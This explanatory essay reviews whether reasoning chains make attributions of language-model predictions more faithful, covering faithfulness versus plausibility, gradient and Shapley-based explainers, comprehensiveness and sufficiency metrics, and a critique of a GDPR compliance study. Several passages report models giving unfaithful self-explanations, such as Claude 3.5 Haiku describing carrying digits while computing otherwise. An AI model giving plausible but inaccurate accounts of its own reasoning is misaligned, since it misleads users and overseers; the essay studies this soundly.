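# Do reasoning chains make explanations of a language model's predictions more faithful?

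## What would it mean for reasoning to make an explanation more faithful?

A reasoning chain is a series of intermediate steps, written in ordinary text, between a question and a language model's answer. Chains often raise accuracy on multi-step problems. They also look like an account of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers use them as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains from 2024 and 2025, and estimates that 21.7% make a central claim that depends on the chain reflecting the model's actual computation. Among medical papers, the share was 40% (14 of 35).

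An older way to explain a model's prediction is to score how much each input token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to it. These scores are called an attribution, and a method that computes them after training, such as LIME or SHAP, is called an explainer. A reasoning chain might therefore improve explanations in at least two ways. It might be a good explanation itself, or it might make the model that uses it easier for an explainer to describe accurately.

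### One prediction and its explanations

Natural language inference is a classification task in which a model decides whether a text entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Llama 2 70B a text about three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, with the hypothesis "The horses are scrawny." The model assigned a probability of 75.0% to neutral and 23.6% to contradiction. When the researchers inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, contradiction rose to 94.4% and neutral fell to 4.9%.

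Here the model answered directly and then gave a stated explanation: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." An attribution for the same prediction would give a score to each word in the text and hypothesis. Taking "joyous" out again lowers the probability of contradiction by about 71 percentage points, so an accurate attribution should give that word a high score.

Now suppose the model has to reason before it answers. It might write (this chain is invented) that joyous horses are probably healthy, that healthy horses are not scrawny, and that the text therefore contradicts the hypothesis. This chain is a third candidate explanation, and it changes the other two. The model could still state its reasons after answering, but with the chain in its context, and an explainer would have to account for a prediction that depends on the chain as well as the original words.

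### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

The horse example shows how much an explanation's faithfulness can differ from its persuasiveness. "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny" is a weak argument, because a thin horse can be happy. Yet it mentions the word whose insertion changed the answer, so it is faithful on the one point the experiment can check. Most readers would be more persuaded by an invented alternative, that horses that can pull three people must be strong and well fed. But the horses were pulling the same three people before the insertion, when the model gave contradiction a probability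 of only 23.6%, so their strength cannot account for the jump.

Barez and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind, from earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

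Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of how such accounts can arise, in which a component is trained on human-written explanations to produce a text for each decision. This training rewards text that resembles what people write, but does nothing to tie the text to the decision. They think explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness may be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads a convincing but wrong account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend.

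Attributions can have the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human ratings and users' success at a task as measures of faithfulness. They also rule out human-provided correct labels, since a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one.

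Nobody observes the process behind a model's answer directly, so most tests of faithfulness rely on the model's behaviour. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), an explanation is faithful if it often cites the concepts that have large causal effects on the answer and seldom cites those with negligible effects. The second condition matters because, as Siegel and colleagues point out, an explanation that simply repeats the whole input would never omit an influential word but would tell the reader nothing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs.

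A model can score well on such a test partly by luck. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, compared 62 models and found that larger ones gave more faithful explanations. They caution that when a problem has one natural solution, a competent model trained to sound plausible will describe that solution, and its explanation will be faithful by coincidence. Inserted words and planted hints are useful because they can make the plausible explanation differ from the true one.

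Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. If faithfulness were all or nothing, it would make little sense to ask whether a reasoning chain makes an explanation *more* faithful.

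### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

Because a reasoning chain comes before the answer, we can ask whether the model used it, which we can't ask of an attribution. Siegel and colleagues (2024) define explanatory faithfulness as whether an explanation reflects how the model decided. Causal faithfulness, in their definition, also requires the prediction to depend on the generated reasoning. Their appendix treats dependence as a separate property to be measured on its own, and the term "causal faithfulness" is clearest when it refers to dependence alone. It then applies only to text the model has before it predicts, while explanatory faithfulness applies to any explanation, including one written after the prediction.

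The sentence about joyous horses has some explanatory faithfulness, but it cannot have any causal faithfulness because the model wrote it after answering. Similarly, a reasoning chain may list the right considerations even though the model would have given the same answer without it. Siegel and colleagues expect this to become more common as stronger models solve more tasks without needing written steps.

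Conversely, an answer sometimes depends on a chain that leaves out what decided it. Suppose the chain says only that these horses sound well cared for and so are not scrawny, and deleting it changes the answer. If the word "joyous" led the model to write that chain, a reader would not learn from it that this word decided the answer. Siegel and colleagues raise a more extreme possibility, that a model comes to use words in its chain in a different sense from the human one. The chain could then affect the answer and still mislead anyone who read it.

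Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give this independence a more exact form. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, what matters in the prompt reaches the answer along the path P → C → A, with no shortcut P → A around the chain. They ask for three things:

- The chain should be informative about the answer, so that the uncertainty left once C is known, H(A | C), is low.
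- The chain should be complete, so that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once C is known: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- The chain should be necessary, so that changing C changes A.

None of these conditions implies the others. A chain can correlate closely with the answer without causing it, and it can be necessary for the answer while leaving out something in the prompt that affected it. The first two conditions concern statistical relations, but testing necessity requires an experiment, because you can't tell from a transcript alone what the model would have answered with a different chain.

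*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) combines both ideas in one definition, and counts faithfulness as high when the chain presents as its support what the model relies on in its behaviour. Barez and colleagues ask for causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and also soundness, meaning that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning. Soundness fits poorly with the other requirements, because a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues themselves grant that this requirement is not strict.

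### Models with a chain and models without one

To test whether reasoning chains help, researchers need to compare a model that receives or writes a chain before it predicts with one that predicts from the input alone. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025), in *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, call the first model explicit and the second implicit. For attributions, chains help if the same explainer produces more faithful scores for the explicit model than for the implicit one.

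*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses "implicit" in a different sense, to mean multi-step inference inside a model's hidden states, the numerical values that its layers compute, with only the answer appearing as text. Here, an implicit model is simply one that writes no chain, whether or not it reasons in that way. An explicit model can also compute things it does not write down. Barez and colleagues give the example of a chain that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then continues with the correct value, 13, without acknowledging the change.

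There are three common ways to get a chain in front of a prediction, and they change different things.

Ikhwantri and Marijan study whether software and contracts comply with rules, using a classifier whose input can include reasoning steps. In one example, the GDPR, the European data protection law, requires a data processor to help its client consult the supervisory authorities. The contract clause promises help with data protection law at the client's expense, and the correct label is entailment. Their test of reasoning chains used longer arguments, generated by other language models, that run from a main claim through sub-claims to evidence. The implicit model received only the two ends of each argument, and the explicit model also received the statements in between. "Reasoning" here means steps supplied to the classifier, which wrote none itself.

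In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of LLaMA-2-7B to write a rationale followed by the label, and another on the labels alone. GPT-3.5 generated the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to a correct answer. Training on rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks overall. It also changed how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues did not compute attributions, but their results are a caution for studies that do, because the explicit and implicit models may differ in skill and confidence as well as in the presence of a chain.

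An instruction to think step by step, or a few worked examples, can be enough to get a model to write out its reasoning. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the comparison is cleaner, though the predictions may still change. Siegel and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 70B on the dataset that contains the scrawny horses. It classified 85.5% of examples correctly when it answered before explaining, and 74.9% when it explained first.

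Models can also learn to write chains by being rewarded for good answers. This is closer to fine-tuning than to prompting because it changes the model's weights, but nobody has to supply the reasoning steps.

### Two rival expectations

It is equally reasonable to expect a reasoning chain to make attribution easier or harder. A small problem in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reasons for both.

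The input is a row of bits, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The answer is 1 if the bits at certain secret positions add up to an odd number and 0 if they add up to an even number. If the secret positions are one, two and four, their bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. Without a chain, the model has to combine all three bits at once, and over random inputs no single bit is correlated with the answer. With a chain, the model tracks whether the sum so far is odd or even, writing 0 after the first secret bit, 1 after the second and 0 after the third, which is the answer. Each step needs only the previous result and one more bit.

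Wen and colleagues proved that a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn the task with chains from a number of examples that grows almost linearly with the length of the row. Without chains, and with limited memory, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of secret bits. After training with chains, the model puts nearly all of its attention at each step on the one bit that the step needs. They also found that attention was more concentrated when pretrained language models processed chains for school mathematics problems.

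The case for **concentration** is that attributions score each token separately, which works best when tokens contribute independently, and a chain breaks one complex dependence into several small ones. This is an inference, because Wen and colleagues measured attention, not the faithfulness of attributions. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that attention is itself an explanation whose faithfulness needs testing.

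At the last step, the model needs only the running total, 1, and the fourth bit. If someone flips the first bit but leaves the written chain as it was, a model that follows its steps still answers 0. If the model rewrites the chain after the flip, the totals become 1 and 0, and the answer becomes 1. Whether the first bit deserves full credit or none therefore depends on whether the model rewrites the chain. This example supports the idea of **rerouting**, in which the chain takes over influence that used to run directly from the input to the answer.

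Researchers who build attribution methods for reasoning models report this difficulty. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan and colleagues (2026) write that existing tools tend to credit a model's own intermediate thoughts instead of the original input. They found that tracing importance back through the chain, even by a single hop, made attributions more faithful. For models that also read images, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) likewise counts both the input's direct contribution and its contribution through reasoning tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) make the more general point that each token a model writes depends on all the tokens before it, so long chains make the computation harder to decompose.

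One approach is to change what the attribution explains. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) holds the model's reasoning and answer fixed, masks words in the prompt, and measures how much less probable the whole response becomes. By that measure the first bit should get credit again, because the first running total can't be predicted without it. But the scores now explain the reasoning and the answer together, rather than the answer alone.

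Rerouting is milder when the steps are part of a classifier's input, because the classifier did not generate them and an explainer can score them like any other words. The risk is that the steps duplicate information in the text. If both the text and the added steps imply that the horses are in good health, removing either one may barely change the prediction, so each can look unimportant. Siegel and colleagues (2025) note the same weakness in tests that insert words, where adding a second sufficient reason has little measurable effect.

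The two expectations lead to different predictions for such a classifier. If the chain concentrates the evidence, removing the top-scored words should lower confidence more in the explicit model than in the implicit one, and if it spreads the evidence, removing them should lower confidence less. Ikhwantri and Marijan ran that comparison and found that confidence dropped more in the explicit model for some pairings of classifier and explainer but not for others.

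## How is the match between attributions and predictions measured?

Ikhwantri and Marijan computed and tested their attributions with a software library that Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) describe in *ferret*. Of the explainers they ran, gradient times input and integrated gradients use the rate at which the model's output changes with its input, while LIME and SHAP hide parts of the text and rerun the model.

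### Explainers that use gradients

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. A number's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes. The gradient-times-input method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each token. ferret does this multiplication by default.

The idea comes from linear models. If a model computes 3a + 2b, with a = 1 and b = 4, then a contributes 3 to the output and b contributes 8. For deep networks, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product of the gradient and the input a reasonable starting point, but they show that it fails where the output levels off. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output depends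 only on x.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a path instead of at a single point. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of any information, to the actual input x. The score for the i-th number in the input is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2, the distance from the baseline to the input, gives x a score of 1, which is the entire change in the output.

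The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to this difference, and to use more points if they don't.

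Completeness fixes the total attribution, but how the method divides it among the tokens depends on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with every embedding value set to zero. They acknowledge that this doesn't correspond to any real text, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

### Explainers that hide words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without looking inside it. For a text, it works like this:

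1. Make many copies of the text with random words missing, and describe each copy by a row of ones and zeros that records which words are present.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class in question.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, with the smallest possible weighted squared error. Its coefficients are the scores.

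Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of words in the linear model so that a person can read it. They tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation was useful because, unlike one a person would have given, it showed that the classifier was using words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in posts labelled atheism.

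LIME's linear model adds up the separate contributions of words, so it can't represent the effect of words that matter only in combination. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even for texts close to the original, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of an input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Imagine revealing the tokens one at a time, in every possible order. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it appears:

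φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all tokens, S is any subset of F that excludes token i, and f(S) is the model's output given only the tokens in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the tokens in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Suppose a text describes some horses as both "joyous" and "plump". A classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 if the text contains either word or both, and 0.30 if it contains neither (these numbers are invented). Removing just one of the words leaves the probability at 0.90, so a test that removes words one at a time would give both a score of zero. Shapley values instead average what each word adds over every order in which the words can be added. Whichever word comes first adds 0.60, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in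 half of the orders, so each gets 0.30, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.90.

Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy it and two other properties. Missing features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

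LIME does not guarantee local accuracy. If we fit its linear model to the four versions of the horse text with equal weights, each word again gets 0.30, but the linear model predicts 1.05 for the full text, which is too high to be a probability. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make LIME's regression produce Shapley values, and named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. It gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, which forces the linear model to match the classifier at both.

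### How Partition SHAP saves computation

Exact Shapley values take a great deal of computation because a text of M tokens has 2ᴹ subsets. At 512 tokens, the limit for the widely used classifier BERT, that is about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets. Ikhwantri and Marijan therefore used Partition SHAP, which is also the version of SHAP in ferret.

Partition SHAP arranges the tokens in a tree. Neighbouring tokens form small groups, which combine into larger groups until one group contains the whole text. Starting from the top, the method divides the credit between the two halves of the text by running the model with both halves visible, with each half alone and with neither. It then divides each half's credit between its two parts in the same way, with the other half either entirely visible or hidden. This takes fewer model runs because it skips every combination in which the other half is partly visible.

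The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the computation they require on a balanced tree grows only as the square of the number of tokens, which is about 260,000 for 512 tokens. For a linear model, they are identical to ordinary Shapley values, according to SHAP's documentation.

A user can also limit how many times the method runs the model. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the method then often assigns credit to a group of neighbouring tokens instead of to individual ones. Because a chain lengthens the input, the same limit may produce coarser scores for an explicit model than for an implicit one.

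Partition SHAP's attributions also depend on how tokens are grouped. When a group contains tokens that carry the same information, Partition SHAP gives the group the credit it would have had as a single feature. This could help with chains that repeat facts from the text. But the two mentions of a fact may be far apart, and a tree built from neighbouring tokens will then put them in different groups. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) reports a similar problem with images, where standard ways of dividing up a picture often don't follow its meaningful parts.

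Two attribution methods can disagree even when both work as designed. If a model is given 1 and 3 and outputs the smaller number, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective. Good mathematical properties therefore aren't enough to decide which attribution to trust, so researchers also test attributions against the model's behaviour.

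### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

The most common tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They call the tokens that supposedly explain a prediction its rationale, r. If x is the full input and m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j, then:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

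sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

The term x∖r means the input without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept. If an attribution is faithful, we expect comprehensiveness to be large and sufficiency to be small.

A researcher has to decide how many of the top-scored tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average length of the evidence that people marked in the same dataset. They also propose averaging the results over several cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens), which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Attanasio and colleagues use cut-offs from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and Ikhwantri and Marijan use the same step size.

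Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give a more general version that averages over every possible cut-off:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ [ f(x) − f(x without the first i tokens in the ranking) ]

In this formula, N is the number of tokens. Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, a choice that can also affect the score.

Because of these differences, a score of 0.4 in one paper may not mean the same as 0.4 in another. Texts in ERASER's natural language inference dataset average 16 tokens, so the 1% and 5% cut-offs both come to less than one token. DeYoung and colleagues' printed formula also includes a step that removes nothing. The fall at that step is zero, which lowers average comprehensiveness.

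### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a classifier reads ten tokens and gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90. An explainer ranks the tokens, and a researcher tests the top one and the top two, which are 10% and 20% of the input.

| Tokens tested | Probability without them | Fall | Probability with only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
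| Top two | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Average (AOPC) | | **0.50** | | **0.175** |

A comprehensiveness of 0.50 means that removing the top two tokens lowered the probability by 50 percentage points on average. The model's confidence therefore depended on having those tokens alongside the rest of the input. But they may not be the two most important tokens, since removing a different pair might have lowered the probability further.

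The result also doesn't reflect the sizes of the attribution scores, because the calculation uses only their order. An explainer that gave the top two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 would get the same result as one that gave them 0.51 and 0.49. Swapping the two tokens would affect only the first row, because the second row covers both tokens in either order.

A sufficiency of 0.175 means that the model kept most of its confidence when it saw only the top tokens. This figure is the average of two unequal falls. The probability falls to 0.60 when the model sees only one token, but stays close to its original value when it sees the pair. Two falls of 0.175 would have given the same average.

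Good sufficiency doesn't show that the rest of the input was irrelevant. If "joyous" is the whole rationale in the example of the joyous, plump horses, hiding "plump" leaves the probability at 0.90, so sufficiency is a perfect 0. Removing "joyous" instead also leaves it at 0.90, so comprehensiveness is 0 too, the score expected for a useless word. Reasoning chains that duplicate the text could produce the same pattern.

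Both tests also run the model on altered text. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that altering an image's pixels may lower a network's output because the result is unlike anything in its training data. Attanasio and colleagues mention the same limitation for their own measures. Some of the fall from 0.90 to 0.50 might therefore occur because the altered sentence is unusual rather than because it lost an important word.

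A random ranking gives a rough idea of how large a fall to expect regardless of which words are removed. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random rankings, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. On the natural language inference dataset, LIME's comprehensiveness was much higher than random, at 0.437 against 0.081, but its sufficiency was only modestly better, at 0.389 against 0.487. This may be because a fragment of a 16-token text gives the model very little information.

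These baselines help interpret one model's score, but they don't make scores comparable between models. Edin and colleagues show that the highest and lowest possible scores also differ from model to model.

### Negative scores

A token gets a negative attribution if it counts against the class being explained. Attanasio and colleagues leave such tokens out of the rationale, which can change the scores a lot. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier gave "Great movie for a great nap!" a 0.92 probability of being positive. Partition SHAP gave each "great" an attribution of 0.35, the highest in the sentence, and its comprehensiveness was 0.41 and its sufficiency 0.09. LIME gave the second "great" −0.24 and scored "nap" highest. Its comprehensiveness was 0.01 and its sufficiency 0.53.

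One version of integrated gradients gave all seven tokens negative scores. Tokens with negative scores are excluded from the rationale, so there was nothing to remove and comprehensiveness was 0.00. Sufficiency is listed as 1.00, presumably as a penalty for an empty rationale, since a fall from 0.92 can't be that large. This version still did better than every other explainer, including Partition SHAP, when each attribution's ranking was compared with the effect of removing each token on its own. Its ranking therefore contained some information, all of which was lost when the negative tokens were excluded.

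The test results can also be negative. If removing the top token raised the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, comprehensiveness would be −0.05. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since the supposed reasons for the prediction were making the model less confident in it. Very small negative values may mean little. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, scores based on the model's attention had a comprehensiveness of −0.002, and random rankings had −0.001.

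Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full input. If keeping the top two tokens gave a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.85, sufficiency at that step would be −0.07. The discarded tokens may have contained evidence against the prediction, or the remaining tokens may have resembled a clear-cut case.

### Should sufficiency be low or near zero?

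Researchers disagree on whether a sufficiency score of −0.07 is better or worse than 0. DeYoung and colleagues mark sufficiency with a downward arrow, meaning that lower is better, and several of their results are below zero, including −0.154 for LIME on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

Edin and colleagues also treat lower sufficiency as better, because they compute it by removing the lowest-scored tokens first and averaging the drops in the model's output. A good ranking puts any tokens that count against the prediction at the bottom. Removing them raises the output, which can make the average negative.

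Ikhwantri and Marijan instead define sufficiency as better when it is close to zero. This makes sense if the rationale is meant to reproduce the original prediction, because a score of 0.97 is as far from the original 0.90 as a score of 0.83 is. But when they compare classifiers with and without chains, they write that sufficiency should ideally decrease. A drop from 0.3 to 0.1 is an improvement under both criteria, but a drop from 0.02 to −0.10 is an improvement only if lower is better. ferret's user guide doesn't resolve this, because it gives sufficiency a range of 0 (best) to 1, which excludes negative values.

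Neither reading is fully satisfactory. A model might start at 0.50, add 0.40 if one word is present and subtract 0.20 if another is. With both words, its output is 0.70. An accurate attribution ranks the supporting word first, and keeping only that word gives 0.90, for a sufficiency of −0.20. If scores nearer zero are better, this attribution is penalized for ranking the words correctly. But a negative score doesn't prove that a ranking is good. Random rankings had a sufficiency of −0.026 on the clinical trial reports, slightly lower than the −0.023 for attention.

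A sufficiency score nearer zero is still the more natural sign that a rationale is enough to produce the same prediction, but applying this standard to an average is risky because positive and negative scores cancel out. Ikhwantri and Marijan single out Partition SHAP on Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, for its sufficiency of 0.006. That figure combines an average of 0.367 on correct predictions with −0.061 on incorrect ones. Averaging the absolute score for each prediction would avoid this problem.

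## Did adding a reasoning chain make fine-tuned classifiers' attributions more faithful?

Ikhwantri and Marijan found mixed results when they added reasoning chains to the input of fine-tuned classifiers. Comprehensiveness rose in at least seven of 12 pairings of classifier and explainer, but sufficiency improved in only two. They nevertheless conclude, in general terms, that reasoning chains make models more explainable.

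### From an assurance case to a reasoning chain

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some required property, such as safety or compliance with a law. Ikhwantri and Marijan use the claim-argument-evidence format, which arranges the argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, sub-claims divide it into parts, arguments explain why the lower statements support the higher ones, and evidence is at the bottom.

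For the GDPR rule about helping a client consult the supervisory authorities, one branch of the tree might look like this (the example is invented):

- **Main claim:** The processor helps its client consult the supervisory authorities.
- **Sub-claim:** The processor gives the client the information that a consultation requires.
- **Argument:** A processor that answers the client's requests promptly is providing that information.
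- **Evidence:** A log shows that the processor answered all 14 requests last year within ten days.

We can turn a branch into a natural language inference problem by treating the evidence as the premise and the main claim as the hypothesis, then asking whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Ikhwantri and Marijan call the task multi-hop inference because getting from the log to the main claim takes three steps, or hops.

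The implicit model gets only the log and the main claim, so it has to infer what the requests were about and why it matters that the processor answered them quickly. The explicit model's input also includes the argument and the sub-claim, so each inference it has to make is smaller.

The classifier reads the whole input at once and outputs a probability for each label. It does not have to follow the steps in order, and it could get most of the benefit from a single intermediate statement that resembles the main claim. Ikhwantri and Marijan describe appending the premises as a simple baseline. Their experiment tests whether attributions become more faithful when a classifier is given reasoning it did not produce, which is a narrower question than whether reasoning makes a model easier to explain.

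### How they built the dataset

Real assurance cases are hard to obtain, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had 13 language models write them. Each prompt contained a GDPR requirement for data processing agreements, a description and rationale, and an instruction to act as a legal expert and write an assurance case in a fixed file format. Each model made five attempts at each of 20 requirements, which gave 1,300 outputs in total.

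Only about a quarter of the files were valid on the first attempt. Qwen2.5-7B got the format right every time, while Gemma 2 27B failed in 95 of 100 attempts. Some outputs copied the template, and others lacked sub-claims or evidence. The researchers asked GPT-4o to reformat the malformed files, which can restore a missing bracket but can't recover evidence that the original model never wrote. They ended up with 1,000 valid cases, 727 from open models and 273 from proprietary ones.

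The dataset has 103,838 premise-hypothesis pairs for training and 12,875 for testing, or more than 100 per case. Ikhwantri and Marijan split it by requirement, using 15 requirements for training and others for testing. This is a harder test than a random split, which would have let the classifiers train on other arguments about the requirements they were tested on.

The split also limits the test set, which can cover at most four of the 19 requirements the paper counts at this stage. Many of the set's 12,875 pairs come from the same arguments and share statements, so they provide much less independent evidence than 12,875 unrelated pairs would. The training and test sets have different requirements but share a style because the same language models wrote cases for both.

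The reported results cover three classifiers: BERT, Legal-BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT pretrained for longer. BERT and RoBERTa are the large versions, with about 334 million parameters each, and Legal-BERT is the base version, about a third as large. Ikhwantri and Marijan fine-tuned the classifiers for 10,000 steps of 32 pairs each, or about three passes through the training data. They then explained the predictions with gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and Partition SHAP.

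These models are small by current standards, and none is designed to write its own chain. In a separate experiment without chains, the researchers prompted two small generative models, GPT-2-XL and Llama 3.2 1B, to check compliance. Neither did much better than guessing, and the results on chains and faithfulness don't include them.

### The chains helped the classifiers answer correctly

Ikhwantri and Marijan scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted entailments that are right) with recall (the share of true entailments that the model finds). The implicit models' F1 fell as the number of hops increased. The explicit models did better on the unseen requirements.

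That is roughly what one would expect, since more hops mean more steps between the evidence and the claim. The explicit model receives everything the implicit model does, plus statements meant to link the evidence to the claim.

So the chains were useful to the classifiers. If the classifiers had ignored them, the faithfulness comparison wouldn't have been interesting, because any change in attributions would have come from chance differences in training or from longer inputs. But better predictions don't imply more faithful attributions. A classifier can become more accurate by combining more pieces of information, which may make its predictions harder to describe with one score per word.

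### Comprehensiveness rose more often than sufficiency improved

Ikhwantri and Marijan show the changes in comprehensiveness in a slope chart, with a line for each pairing from the implicit model's score to the explicit model's. Their discussion gives the direction of the changes but not the size. They count a rise in comprehensiveness and a fall in sufficiency as improvements.

| Classifier | Explainer | Did comprehensiveness improve? | Did sufficiency improve? |
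|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT | All four | Yes | No |
| RoBERTa | LIME | Yes | Yes |
| RoBERTa | Integrated gradients | Yes | Slightly |
| RoBERTa | Gradient times input | Yes | No |
| RoBERTa | Partition SHAP | No | No |
| BERT | Partition SHAP | No | No |
| BERT | The other three | Unclear | No |

The BERT results are uncertain because the paper's wording is ambiguous. It lists "the BERT model and RoBERTa models with PartSHAP" as exceptions, which could mean that BERT is an exception with every explainer or only with Partition SHAP. Comprehensiveness improved in seven of the 12 pairings on the first reading and in 10 on the second. Both measures improved in only two pairings, RoBERTa with LIME and RoBERTa with integrated gradients.

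Only those two pairings clearly fit the idea that a chain concentrates the evidence in a few words. For Legal-BERT, removing the top-scored words disrupted the prediction more after a chain was added, but those words alone were no better at reproducing it.

One explanation is that the explicit Legal-BERT depends on its top-scored words in combination with the rest of the text. In the log example, the words "answered" and "requests" might be essential to the prediction but mean little without the statement that connects requests to consultations. Another is that the explicit model was more confident to begin with, so its confidence could drop further on both tests.

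The discussion of the results also doesn't separate top-scored words in the appended chain from those in the original premise. If most were in the chain, higher comprehensiveness would mean that the classifier relied on the chain and that the explainer detected this. The attributions would then be faithful to the explicit model, but a compliance officer would learn little from them about which words in the evidence mattered.

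### The paper's answers differ in strength

Ikhwantri and Marijan accurately report, in answering their research question about faithfulness, that the synthetic reasoning improved comprehensiveness for some combinations of model and explainer, but improved sufficiency only for RoBERTa with LIME and integrated gradients. In the conclusion, they drop these qualifications and state that adding intermediate reasoning chains increases explainability as measured by the faithfulness metrics.

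The narrower answer is better. The faithfulness metrics were comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and sufficiency failed to improve in 10 of 12 pairings. The general statement holds only if sufficiency counts for little. Ikhwantri and Marijan give a reason to discount sufficiency, based on their other experiment, which used real agreements.

### Correct and incorrect predictions on real agreements

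In that experiment, the classifiers checked clauses from real data processing agreements against GDPR requirements, with no chains involved. Ikhwantri and Marijan trained two of the four classifiers with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They then compared the attributions for correct predictions with those for incorrect ones. The results for LIME were:

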